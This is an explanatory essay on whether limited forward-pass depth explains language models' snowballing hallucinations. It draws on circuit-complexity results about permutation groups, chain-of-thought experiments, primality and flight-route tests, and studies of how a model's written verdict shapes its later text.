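- A task is maximally serial if the ceiling falls to the accuracy of guessing.

What counts as "sufficiently long" depends on the circuit's depth and size, so the definitions do not give a length at which a particular model must fail.

An inherently serial task can still be easy on almost all inputs. One example in the paper uses A5, the set of 60 permutations of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps, which includes the moves in the worked example. Suppose that almost every list contains at most three permutations that move anything. A shallow circuit can find those by counting and multiply them, so its accuracy approaches 1 even though it fails on the rare difficult lists. Inherent seriality is therefore not enough to support the hypothesis about hallucination,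 which predicts frequent errors on the questions that people actually ask.

When the lists are random, the ceiling depends on which set of permutations, or other mathematical group, the entries come from.

| Entries in the list | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of a 60-position dial (Z60) | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| A4 × Z5, a group of 60 elements in which order matters | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
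| S5, all 120 permutations of five objects | 1/120 | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| A5, the 60 even permutations | 1/60 | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

For S5, a circuit can do twice as well as guessing by counting how many permutations in the list consist of an odd number of swaps. This count determines whether the product is odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 candidates. The shortcut doesn't help with A5, because every permutation in it is even. A4 × Z5 is a solvable group, meaning it can be broken down into stages in which order doesn't matter. This structure lets a shallow circuit find the whole product.

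### From one hard list to all lists

The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different implies only that a shallow circuit fails on some lists of A5 elements. He and colleagues use this conjecture to show that such a circuit can do no better than guessing on A5. Their method disguises any list as a random one, building on a 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola.

Take a list g₁, g₂, …, gₙ and draw random permutations h₀, h₁, …, hₙ. Replace each entry as follows:

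gᵢ becomes hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ · gᵢ · hᵢ

When the new list is multiplied together, every h except h₀ and hₙ is next to its own inverse and cancels out. This leaves h₀⁻¹ · (g₁g₂…gₙ) · hₙ, so anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original product. But the new list is completely random, whatever the original list was.

Suppose a shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists. We could run it on many disguised copies of a difficult list in parallel, then compare the distribution of its answers with a stored record of its usual errors. This would give the correct answer for every list, still at constant depth, which the conjecture rules out. The argument fails for S5 because a circuit's advantage there might come only from computing whether the result is an odd or even permutation, and repeated runs would provide no further information.

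The proof uses a slightly stronger form of the conjecture than usual, in which shallow circuits fail for every sufficiently large n rather than just for infinitely many values of n. With the standard form, the results hold for infinitely many lengths.

A version of this limit holds without any conjecture if the network's precision is constant, though that is a less realistic model of its arithmetic. One pass then falls within AC0, and parity takes the place of A5. By a theorem of Johan Håstad, the highest possible accuracy is then very close to 1/2, the accuracy of a coin toss.

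### Three theorems about the chain

He and colleagues use the ceiling to prove three theorems about any transformer, regardless of its training. The theorems do not depend on the conjecture, which the researchers use only to calculate the ceiling for S5 or A5.

**Necessity.** Suppose someone replaces a model's chain with text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, such as dots or a copy of the question. The model's accuracy then can't exceed the ceiling, because the passes that wrote the original chain have no effect on the answer. What remains is a shallow circuit that writes the replacement, followed by one pass that reads it.

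No shallow process can reproduce the chains of a model that beats the ceiling. Total variation distance measures the difference. It is 0 if two processes produce the same chains equally often and 1 if they never produce the same chain. Averaged over inputs, the distance must be at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that is always right on A5, that minimum is 59/60, so a shallow process would produce almost entirely different chains. A method for shortening chains can therefore remove repetition, but it cannot reduce the reasoning on a serial task to a fixed number of tokens.

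The model states its answer in one forward pass after the chain of thought ends, so a shallow circuit must be able to compute the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does.

The theorems concern the information the written tokens carry, so the chain does not have to be readable or describe accurately how the model reached its answer. The theorems would also hold for a chain written in a private code.

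### Small transformers on the permutation problem

To test the predictions, He and colleagues trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, from scratch on lists of 8 to 128 entries. Models that learned to write the running product reached 1.000 accuracy on A5 at every length. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the guessing rate of 1/60, or 0.0167.

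The models still did poorly without their chains of thought after reinforcement learning. The researchers trained them further on lists of 32 permutations with three algorithms, rewarding only the final answer. The models then scored between 0.709 and 0.804 with their chains of thought and between 0.014 and 0.019 without them.

Tests of models that never write a chain are more informative about depth. During training, He and colleagues gave these models the correct running product at every position in the list, so a lack of feedback could not explain a failure. They then measured how far into the list a model could compute the product correctly in one pass.

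| Layers | Approximate number of A5 permutations the model could multiply in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 8 | 110 |

For the models with two and four layers, this number stayed about the same however long the full list was. Doubling the layers nearly quadrupled it. Within its limit, a model could do well without a chain. With eight layers, it still had an accuracy of 0.886 on lists of 64. An answer-first model can therefore get a serial problem right if the problem is small enough for its layers.

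A4 × Z5 gave a different result. Its ceiling is 1, so a shallow circuit exists that multiplies lists of any length, but at 128 entries the models without a chain scored only 1/4. A model would get that score by computing the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order, then guessing among the four remaining candidates. On the dial problem, where counting is enough, the models got everything right. They had learned the solution based on counting but not the more complicated one. So when a model fails to solve a problem in one pass, a network with the same design may still be able to.

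In another experiment, He and colleagues trained models to write only some of the running products, so that each written step had to cover several permutations. All of these models did no better than guessing, and only those that wrote every product succeeded. The theorems do not predict that every product must be written. A chain with half as many steps still grows with the list, and a four-layer model can multiply about 30 permutations in one pass. The failure with shorter chains probably has more to do with what the models managed to learn than with what they could compute.

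### Open models with their chains erased

He and colleagues also gave the A5 problem to Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, describing it in words as a series of rotations of an object. The largest model had an accuracy of 0.62 on lists of four rotations and 0.29 on lists of eight when it used its full chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, or with filler in its place, no model scored above 0.030 at any length.

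This looks like the result for the small transformers, but it is much weaker evidence of a limit on depth. Without a chain, the models did equally badly on Z60 and A4 × Z5, which are not serial. They also failed with only four rotations, although a trained two-layer network can handle about eight. They probably never learned to do this kind of task in a single pass. Even with chains, none of them scored above 0.075 on lists longer than eight.

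The researchers then tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models based on DeepSeek-R1 on competition-style mathematics problems from MATH-500 and harder ones from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition. They let each model finish its reasoning, changed the reasoning text, and made the model answer immediately.

Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 points on AIME 2025.

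Cutting the chain short had a more gradual effect. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024.

| Share of the chain kept | Accuracy | Share of problems in which the kept part already contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| 75% | 0.600 | 0.683 |

The model was mostly right when the answer had already appeared in the text, which is consistent with the Locality theorem. Shuffling the sentences of the full chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045 on any model or benchmark, presumably because the sentence that stated the answer was still intact. Shuffling the individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing the chain, although the answer survived in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He and colleagues attribute this to the serial computation needed to put the tokens back in order. A simpler explanation is that a random shuffle destroys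 the information about which number in the chain is the answer, and no amount of computation could restore it.

Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach on these benchmarks in one forward pass. The experiments show that these models rely heavily on what they have written, and the accuracy that remains without it is what they can already do in one pass. A better-trained model might do more in one pass, so the 0.52 to 0.82 drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much serial computation the problems need. He and colleagues also tested 19 versions of Qwen3 models that had gone through reinforcement learning, some with random rewards, and found the same pattern.

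### Whether TC0 is really smaller than NC1

The claim that one pass cannot multiply long lists of permutations still depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different, which appears to be unproven as of early December 2026. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online collection of open problems, listed the question as open on 10 August, and He and colleagues did the same in September. AI systems have settled many related questions since then. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's list of results an OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, includes a proof that random choices add no power to computers with logarithmic memory (L = RL = BPL). It does not include a proof that TC0 and NC1 are different or that they are equal.

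The most prominent later result came on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both published computer-checked proofs that two classes called VP and VNP are different. These classes concern circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of operating on bits. Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the proofs show such circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table of numbers. Fortnow points out in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this does not imply the corresponding statement about ordinary Boolean circuits, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

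A proof that P and NP are different would not settle whether TC0 and NC1 are different, because TC0 and NC1 both lie inside P. The P versus NP problem was also still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

The known lower bounds for TC0 are surprisingly close to what is needed to separate it from NC1. A threshold circuit of depth d that computes the parity of n input bits must have at least about n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) wires, where c is about 2.41. This is n^1.17 at depth 2 and n^1.00015 at depth 10, barely more than one wire per input bit. As *TC0 wires* explains, Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that a bound of the same form would separate the two classes if it held for one of the hardest problems in NC1 and for every c above 1. The most common type of argument about circuits probably cannot prove such a bound, because TC0 circuits seem able to produce output that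 looks random to any efficient test. Aaronson expects diagonalization, the method behind the VP and VNP proofs, to avoid this obstacle in its own setting.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that a paper by an OpenAI model contains the first proof that checking a list for duplicates takes a Boolean circuit whose size grows faster than the list. But a shallow circuit can do that check by comparing all pairs of entries at once, so the problem is already in TC0 and cannot separate TC0 from a larger class.

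There is also some chance that the conjecture is false and TC0 equals NC1. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Aaronson then lowered his confidence that P and NP are different from 97% to 95%, and raised it to 96% after the VP and VNP proofs. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, the three theorems about chains would still be true, but they would place no limit on A5 because its ceiling would be 1. The small transformers' collapse on long lists would then need the same explanation as their failure on A4 × Z5, that a shallow solution exists but training does not find it.

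## Whether the test questions are too hard for one forward pass

The theorems about forward passes describe what happens as inputs grow, but Zhang and colleagues asked about numbers of four or five digits and maps of 14 cities. A problem can be hard in the worst case, or hard on average for long inputs, and still be easy at those sizes. The theory that Zhang and colleagues cite covers only the worst case. To predict the errors in the experiment, a theory would have to show that a network with about as many layers as GPT-4 cannot reliably answer questions about five-digit numbers or twelve flights.

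Average-case hardness doesn't support the hypothesis either. Under the definition that He and colleagues use, each of the three question sets has a ceiling of 1, because all the questions in a set have the same answer and a circuit that always gives that answer makes no mistakes. Primality isn't hard on average for randomly chosen numbers, because primes become rarer as numbers grow. About one number in nine between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, so a circuit that always answers "not prime" is right 89% of the time. Among numbers with 100 digits, about one in 230 is prime, and the same circuit is right more than 99% of the time. A fair test of average-case hardness would need equal numbers of primes and of composites without small factors.

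### Primes below 20,000

Every composite number below 20,000 has a prime factor no larger than 141, the square root of 20,000 rounded down. There are 34 primes up to 141, so 34 divisions are enough to test any number in the set. The divisions don't depend on each other, so a network can do them all in parallel and then check whether any left no remainder.

Shallow circuits can also do the divisions themselves. Allender (2023) recounts in *Parting Thoughts and Parting Shots* that Beame, Cook and Hoover found a way to divide in TC0 in 1986, and that Hesse, Allender and Barrington later showed how to construct the circuits by a much simpler procedure.

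Numbers this small don't even require a general method of division. GPT-4 receives 9677 as the tokens 967 and 7, and 9677 = 967 × 10 + 7. A network could store the remainder of every three-digit token for each of the 34 primes, then combine the stored values:

| Prime | Remainder of 967 | That remainder × 10 + 7 | Remainder of 9677 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 17 | 3 |
| 11 | 10 | 107 | 8 |
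| 13 | 5 | 57 | 5 |
| 97 | 94 | 947 | 74 |

None of the remainders in the last column is zero, so none of these primes divides 9677. A five-digit number such as 10733 splits into 107 and 33, and the same method works with 100 in place of 10. In a transformer, one attention step could bring the first token's remainders to the position of the second token. A feedforward step could then combine each pair, and another could check for a zero. The whole computation would take a small number of layers, even if a real network needed several for each step.

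A model could also have memorized which numbers are prime. There are only 2,094 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, and lists of them are easy to find on the web. A model with billions of parameters has room to store them all.

So the second premise is false for the prime questions, at least as a claim about what a network of this kind can compute. But GPT-4's error rate suggests that it hadn't learned either method, or that it didn't use what it had learned.

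### What is known about larger primes

Trial division soon becomes impractical as numbers grow. The smallest prime factor of a 100-digit composite number can have 50 digits, and no circuit of reasonable size can try every prime of up to 50 digits. If testing primality requires serial computation, it would have to be for numbers this large.

Zhang and colleagues argue in a footnote that primality testing is probably too hard for one forward pass. They note that it is in P and that it "cannot be in TC0 unless it is also in L". The second statement is true, but it doesn't show that primality testing is outside TC0, because every problem in TC0 is also in L. To show that, we would need a reason to believe that primality testing is not in L, and there is no standard conjecture that it isn't. They also treat a low-memory primality test as if it would have to factor the number, but many tests can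 show that a number is composite without finding any of its factors.

The argument does work for graph connectivity, because that problem is complete for its class, meaning that every other problem in the class can be rewritten as an instance of it. If shallow circuits could solve a complete problem, they could solve every problem in its class. Nobody has shown that primality is complete for L, P or any similar class.

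Mathematicians have proved something much weaker. *A Lower Bound for Primality* (Allender, Saks and Shparlinski, 1999) showed that recognising primes is at least as hard as counting. The proof shows how a shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates could count the 1s in a row of bits if it also had a gate for recognising primes.

1. **Spread out the bits.** To find out whether the number of 1s is a multiple of 3, the circuit puts a 0 between neighbouring bits. The original bits now have the place values 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, all of which leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The new number therefore has the same remainder as the number of 1s. For example, 1011 becomes 1000101, which is 69 in binary. This is a multiple of 3, and the row has three 1s.

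2. **Look for primes.** The circuit adds many different multiples of 3 to the new number and sends each sum to the special gate. If the number is a multiple of 3, all the sums are too, so none of them can be prime except 3 itself. Otherwise, some of the sums will almost certainly be prime. The row 1001 becomes 65, for instance, and 65 + 6 is 71, a prime.

3. **Repeat with other divisors.** The remainders for 3, 5, 7 and a few more primes are enough to work out the exact count.

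Constant-depth circuits made only of AND, OR and NOT gates can't count unless they are enormous, so they can't recognise primes either. This limits transformers with fixed numerical precision, but not those with the more realistic precision that Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes. The result shows that primality is at least as hard as everything in TC0, but primality could still be in TC0 itself.

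That was still the best lower bound in 2023, when Allender wrote that he was "not very confident" that primality is hard for any larger class. He offered $1,000 for solving a more modest problem. The 1999 proof shows that shallow circuits for the second step exist, but not how to construct them efficiently, even though checking whether a number is a multiple of 3 should be easier than checking whether it is composite.

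### Where a large primality test looks serial

The test that Gary Miller published in 1976 helps to isolate the part of the problem that may need many dependent steps. To test an odd number N, write N − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd, and choose a smaller number a, called the base. N passes if one of these conditions holds:

aᵈ ≡ 1 (mod N)

a^(2ʳ × d) ≡ −1 (mod N), for some r from 0 to s − 1

Here "mod N" means that only the remainder after division by N matters, so −1 is the same as N − 1. A prime passes for every base it does not divide, while a composite number can pass for some bases but fails for others.

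For 9677, N − 1 is 2² × 2419, so the test with base 2 starts by computing 2²⁴¹⁹ mod 9677. The usual method squares the previous remainder at each step, doubling the result where the exponent calls for it:

| Exponent of 2 | Remainder after division by 9677 |
|---|---|
| 9 | 512 |
| 18 | 865 |
| 37 | 6192 |
| 75 | 1180 |
| 151 | 7501 |
| 302 | 2923 |
| 604 | 8815 |
| 1209 | 5507 |
| 2419 | 8339 |
| 4838 | 9676 |

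The last remainder is N − 1, so 9677 passes. It also passes with base 3. No composite number below 1,373,653 passes with both bases, so 9677 is prime.

A large number may need many more bases, but a circuit can try them in parallel. Miller showed that trying every base up to about 2 × (ln N)² is enough, with the factor of 2 coming from later work by Eric Bach. The bound depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved statement about how evenly primes are distributed among different remainders. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's Claude. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it covers the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the version Miller's test needs. Rubinstein checked both the original computer-checked proof, which had about 17 million lines, and a version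 of about 76,000 lines that followed within a week, and found no errors.

The proof therefore makes Miller's test fully reliable, but it has little effect on the question about circuits. A circuit for numbers of a given length can have a list of suitable bases built in, and mathematicians already knew that, for every length, such a list exists with no more bases than the numbers have bits. The proof provides an explicit list, though a longer one.

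The remaining part is modular exponentiation, the calculation in the table. Each row depends on the row before it, and the number of rows grows with the number of digits in N. Computing the whole power first and dividing once at the end would avoid this chain, but the power quickly becomes too large to write down. For example, 2²⁴¹⁹ has 729 digits, and for a 100-digit N the power could have more digits than there are atoms in the universe. A TC0 circuit can combine a few squarings into one step, but the number of steps still grows with the number of digits in N.

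According to the abstract of *The parallel complexity of exponentiating polynomials over finite fields*, no efficient parallel method for modular exponentiation was known in 1988. Bernstein and Sorenson (2007), in *Modular exponentiation via the explicit Chinese remainder theorem*, found a parallel algorithm for n-bit numbers that takes time proportional to n / log log n with a reasonable number of processors, which is only slightly better than one step per bit. They also cite a much faster method by Joachim von zur Gathen, but it requires the modulus to have only small prime factors, which rules out large primes.

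It is therefore reasonable to suspect that testing whether a very large number is prime takes more computation than one forward pass provides. Even a proof that modular exponentiation is serial would not settle this, because there could be a shallow primality test that doesn't use it.

The chain is short for the numbers in the experiment. Reaching the last row for 9677 takes 12 squarings, including the small ones before the table's first row. A network with 96 layers could use eight layers for each squaring. The slowest method in this section might therefore fit into a single pass, and trial division needs far less depth.

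### The flight questions are two lookups deep

Zhang and colleagues describe graph connectivity as complete for L, which is correct for graphs whose connections go both ways. The flight questions use one-way connections, and that version is the standard complete problem for NL, a class that contains L and may be larger. The general problem is therefore at least as hard as they suggest, and no fixed network can solve it for graphs of every size unless TC0 and NL are the same class.

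But the experiment used only one small map. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print in full, a traveller wants to go from B to E, and the 12 flights form this pattern (all flights go downward):

```
        B                       N
      /   \                   /   \
     F     M                 H     G
    / \   / \               / \   / \
   K   D J   I             A   E L   C
```

No route on the map has more than two flights. Every city except B and N has exactly one flight arriving, so the quickest way to answer is to work backward from the destination:

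1. Find the flight that arrives at E. It comes from H.
2. Find the flight that arrives at H. It comes from N.
3. Compare N with the starting city, B. They are different, so there is no route.

The two lookups can even happen at the same time. One part of the network finds that B has flights to F and M, while another finds that only H has a flight to E. Since H is neither F nor M, the answer is "No".

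Attention is good at looking things up in the prompt. A transformer could use one attention step to link each flight's departure city to its arrival city, another to do the lookups and a third to compare the results. Even with some extra layers for reading the question, this would use only a small part of a large model's depth.

The choice of cities rules out one-step shortcuts, but every question in the set can be answered in two steps. GPT-4 invented a route from city F to city I with five flights, more than twice as many as any real route on the map.

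A harder version would need longer routes as well as more cities. Even then, the network could combine flights in pairs, as with the list of permutations, and double the number of flights it covers with each round. Ten rounds would cover a route of 1,024 flights, so the map would have to be much bigger than the one in the experiment before a large model failed for lack of depth.

### Senators and stored facts

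The senator questions require no chain of calculation. To find out whether any senator from New Hampshire attended Dartmouth, a model has to match the state's senators with the colleges they went to, which database programmers call a join. The model can check each senator independently, so a longer list needs more width but no extra depth.

The problem also has no obvious way to grow, so a theorem about ever longer inputs doesn't apply to it. The number of states is fixed, the researchers used a short list of colleges, and a table with one entry for each pair of state and college could in principle hold all the relevant facts about past senators.

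One pass could still be a poor way to recall the facts. The model has to retrieve the senators' names before it can find their colleges. If the network stores a senator's college in an earlier layer than the one where the name becomes available, the model can't use that fact until it has written the name and started another pass. This could explain why both OpenAI models answered every senator question correctly when they reasoned first. The problem would then be where the network stores its facts, and rearranging them within the same number of layers could solve it.

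The three-part questions don't require a longer chain of dependent steps either. The three numbers, states or pairs of cities are independent problems, so a network can work on them in parallel, although it has more to keep track of.

### Shallow solutions that training misses

If one pass is deep enough for all three sets, something other than depth must explain the errors. The simplest explanation is that a shallow solution exists but the models never learned it, as happened when He and colleagues trained small transformers on the group A4 × Z5. Researchers distinguish a network's expressivity, meaning what it could compute with the right weights, from its learnability, meaning what training gets it to compute.

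Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan (2024) studied a route problem of this kind in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Their map, called a path-star graph, has a central point with several arms of equal length. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the centre and the end of one arm. The model has to write the route from the centre to that end.

The only difficult token is the first one after the centre, because it determines which arm the model follows. To choose correctly, the model has to trace the route back from the goal before it writes anything. Every later point has just one connection leading outward, so the model can look up the rest of the route one step at a time.

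This makes the problem easy to solve but hard to learn. In standard training, a model predicts each token of a correct answer while seeing all the correct tokens before it. It quickly learns to look up the next connection, which gives the right result for almost every token. It can then learn to plan ahead only from the first choice, which isn't enough. Trained models chose the first step about as accurately as if they had picked an arm at random, so with five arms they would be right about a fifth of the time.

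Bachmann and Nagarajan found that the model learned the task when it wrote the route in reverse, from the goal back to the centre. Each token then needs only one lookup, so this result isn't clear evidence about depth. They got clearer evidence by hiding the earlier tokens of the answer during training, so that the model could no longer rely on the easy lookups. In some cases it then learned to write the route in the original order, including the difficult first step. The same kind of network could therefore work out the first step in one pass, but the usual training had failed to teach it.

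A model that answers "Yes" or "No" to a flight question is in a similar position, since its first token is harder to produce than the explanation that follows. But Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models specifically for their task, while GPT-4 learned from general text. Their experiment shows that training can cause such a failure, but not that it caused GPT-4's.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next point on a route to a goal in graphs with one-way links. Models trained on ordinary random graphs tended to learn shortcuts that failed on longer routes. They learned to search properly when the researchers chose training examples that included enough difficult routes and ruled out the shortcuts.

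The researchers then examined what the trained networks were doing. For each point on the graph, the network stored a set of points reachable from it, and each layer combined these sets to cover longer distances. The search distance can therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers, just as it does when the number of flights doubles in each round. A route of two flights is well within this method's range.

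Larger graphs were still harder to learn, and neither making the models bigger nor letting them write out the search step by step solved the problem. The failure of written steps counts against an explanation based only on the depth of one pass, because those steps would supply the missing depth.

A model may also fail to use a method it has learned. GPT-4 had surely learned to check a number's last digit, but its plain "Yes" or "No" answers in Chen and colleagues' test were little better than guesses. Ordinary text rarely contains questions like these followed by an immediate correct answer, so models have had little training in producing one.

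Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying the size of the problems. If depth is the limit, a model should do well on small problems and fail beyond a certain size, and models with more layers should fail only at larger sizes. He et al. found this pattern in their small transformers. For the original questions, researchers could use matched sets of primes and composites with two to twenty digits, and maps with routes of one, two, four or more flights. If a model fails on even the shortest routes, a lack of depth is not the reason.

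### What newer models can answer directly

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested more recent models in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025). He gave them fairly easy competition mathematics problems and made them answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. For each model, he then estimated how long a skilled human would take to solve problems that the model had a 50% chance of solving.

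For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the result was about 3.5 minutes. Greenblatt estimated that this figure had been doubling roughly every nine months. If that trend continued, the best models of late 2026 would reach about nine minutes. The times are approximate because he had Opus 4.5 judge how long a typical participant in the AIME competition would need.

A problem that takes a person several minutes usually involves multiple steps, but a model may not perform the same steps in the same order. It can work on parts of the problem in parallel, recall results from training or find a shortcut. Whether a person needs to reason through a problem is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can solve it in one forward pass.

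Greenblatt also tested whether adding text with no new information to the prompt helps. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (2025), he reported that Opus 4.5's accuracy on one set of problems rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included filler such as a row of counting numbers. Repeating the problem several times had about the same effect. Neither change adds layers, so on some problems the model must have needed more room for parallel work, or more chances to process the question, rather than more depth.

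His tests of factual recall are closer to the senator questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026) covers questions where a model needs the answer to one factual question to answer the next. For example, a model might have to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. It has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, without writing down the age first.

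| Model | Two facts in sequence | Three facts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On questions that required recalling four facts in sequence, all the models scored at or near chance. So a model can still link only a limited number of recalled facts in one forward pass, but that limit has risen considerably since GPT-4.

GPT-4's low score also fits its poor results on the senator questions, which require going from a state to its senators and from each senator to a college. Gemini 3 Pro answered most of the two-fact questions correctly in the same setting, so a transformer can link two facts in one pass. GPT-4 was bad at this, and the reasons could include its training, its size and the way it stored facts.

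Greenblatt did not test primality or flight routes, and companies don't publish the number of layers in these models, so some of the improvement may come from deeper networks. But the shallow methods for the original questions need so few steps that GPT-4 probably had enough layers for them. Its errors probably had more to do with what it had learned to do before writing its first word.

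## How a stated verdict shapes the text that follows

Too little computation probably doesn't explain most of the wrong verdicts in the snowballing experiment. But premise 4, that a wrong verdict can lead the model to write a false explanation, could still be true whatever caused the verdict.

In an answer-first output, the model draws its explanation from this probability distribution, where the bar means "given":

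P(explanation | question, verdict)

Researchers say the explanation is conditioned on the verdict. This is true whenever a model states its answer first, so it is not evidence for premise 4. The relevant measure is how much the explanation would change if the verdict were different.

### Two accounts that fit the same data

In one account, the written verdict causes the false claim. Once the model has written "No", a factorization is the natural continuation, so it makes one up. In the other, the network leans towards an answer while it processes the question, and this leaning causes both the verdict and the false claim, with no added effect from the written word. Later passes still have access to the internal vectors from the question, so a leaning could affect the explanation without going through the verdict token.

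Suppose a model answers 100 questions about primes, using greedy decoding. It leans towards "No" on 80 of them and writes "No" each time, and 72 of those explanations (90%) contain a false factorization. It leans towards "Yes" on the other 20 and writes "Yes" each time, and one of those explanations (5%) contains a false factorization. Both accounts fit these results. They make different predictions only if a researcher replaces the verdict by hand and lets the model continue.

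| Leaning | Written verdict | False factorizations if the word is the cause | False factorizations if the leaning is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | "No" (model's own) | 90% | 90% |
| "Yes" | "Yes" (model's own) | 5% | 5% |
| "No" | "Yes" (swapped) | 5% | 90% |
| "Yes" | "No" (swapped) | 90% | 5% |

If the leaning were the only cause, replacing "No" with "Yes" would often produce a self-contradictory response, with "Yes" followed by a factorization. A result between 5% and 90% would mean both the word and the leaning matter.

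When someone replaces the model's verdict, the probability of the explanation that follows is usually written P(explanation | question, do(verdict)), where "do" means that the verdict was set rather than observed. For a fixed question, this equals the ordinary conditional probability P(explanation | question, verdict), because the model computes each token from the text so far, regardless of who wrote it. The two can differ when researchers compare different questions, because the questions that lead to "No" may have other things in common. With greedy decoding, the model gives only one verdict per question, so researchers have to set the other verdict themselves to see what the model would write after it.

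In Chakrabarti's data on long factual answers, the largest model was 2.85 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. Counting only the responses that contained both kinds of claim reduced the ratio to 1.71. Much of the original correlation therefore came from topics the model knew either well or badly throughout.

Zhang and colleagues' follow-up questions do not separate the two accounts either. A new session removes the verdict, but also the original question, any leaning that came with it and the rest of the explanation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which compares checking a model's work in the same session and in a new one, has a similar limitation. It suggests that a new session helps because the model no longer treats the text as its own output, but does not measure this directly.

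### Showing a model its own answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) varied only whether a model could see its earlier answer to a question. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They then prompted it for a final choice, either showing its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx".

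The second prompt also described advice from a fictional language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was hidden, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as a figure from 50% to 100%. The researchers tested 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations. The table shows how often Gemma's final answer differed from its first.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
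|---|---|---|
| Hidden | About 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | Near 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Mean | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% is not a published figure, but follows from the others in its column.)

The question was the same in both columns, so any leaning it caused should have been the same too. The written answer must therefore have had its own effect. It also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it contained no new information about the city.

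Three further experiments looked at possible reasons:

- **Copying.** The model might have repeated its first answer without considering the question again. To test this, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was not just copying. It still kept the wrong answer to a trivial question about a quarter of the time, though some of the advice may have favoured the wrong number.

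- **Facts that are hard to recall.** A visible answer might outweigh knowledge that the model has to retrieve from training. The researchers made up some cities and listed 400 latitudes in the prompt, so that the model could look up everything it needed, as with the flight questions. It still changed its answer much less often when it could see it (17.2% against 33.2%).

- **Whose answer it is.** When the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model, showing it made no significant difference. The model changed it 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

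Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models have a drive to be consistent with themselves. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed their answers less often when they could see their earlier answers. But the models in these experiments only had to pick an option again, so while the results show that a written verdict makes a model more likely to repeat it, they don't show that it makes the model invent facts to support it.

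### Planting a wrong answer

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests the effect of a verdict more directly, by writing a wrong answer into the model's own reply and letting the model continue. It tests 14 open models that do not reason before answering and, for comparison, also puts the same wrong answer in the user's message. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions with a wrong final answer, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a mistake in the solution, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes made by language models.

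In one example, the question of what 1 + 1 equals was followed by a statement that the answer is 3. The model stopped there when the statement was in its own reply, but explained that the answer was 2 when the statement was in the user's message.

Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in model's reply) / P(correct | error in user's message)

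Here "correct" means that the model ends with the right answer. A model that recovers from 90.6% of the errors in user messages but only 46.2% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 49%. The average blind spot for the 14 models was 64.5%. On the trivial questions, the blind spot ranged from 18% for Qwen2.5-7B to 83% for Llama-3.1-8B.

These models could often have corrected the error but did not. However, the score treats a model that gives false reasons for a wrong answer the same as one that adds nothing, and only the first would be snowballing. None of the planted answers was a "Yes" or "No" to one of the original prime or flight questions, so the experiment does not measure how often swapping one for the other would produce a false factorization or an invented flight.

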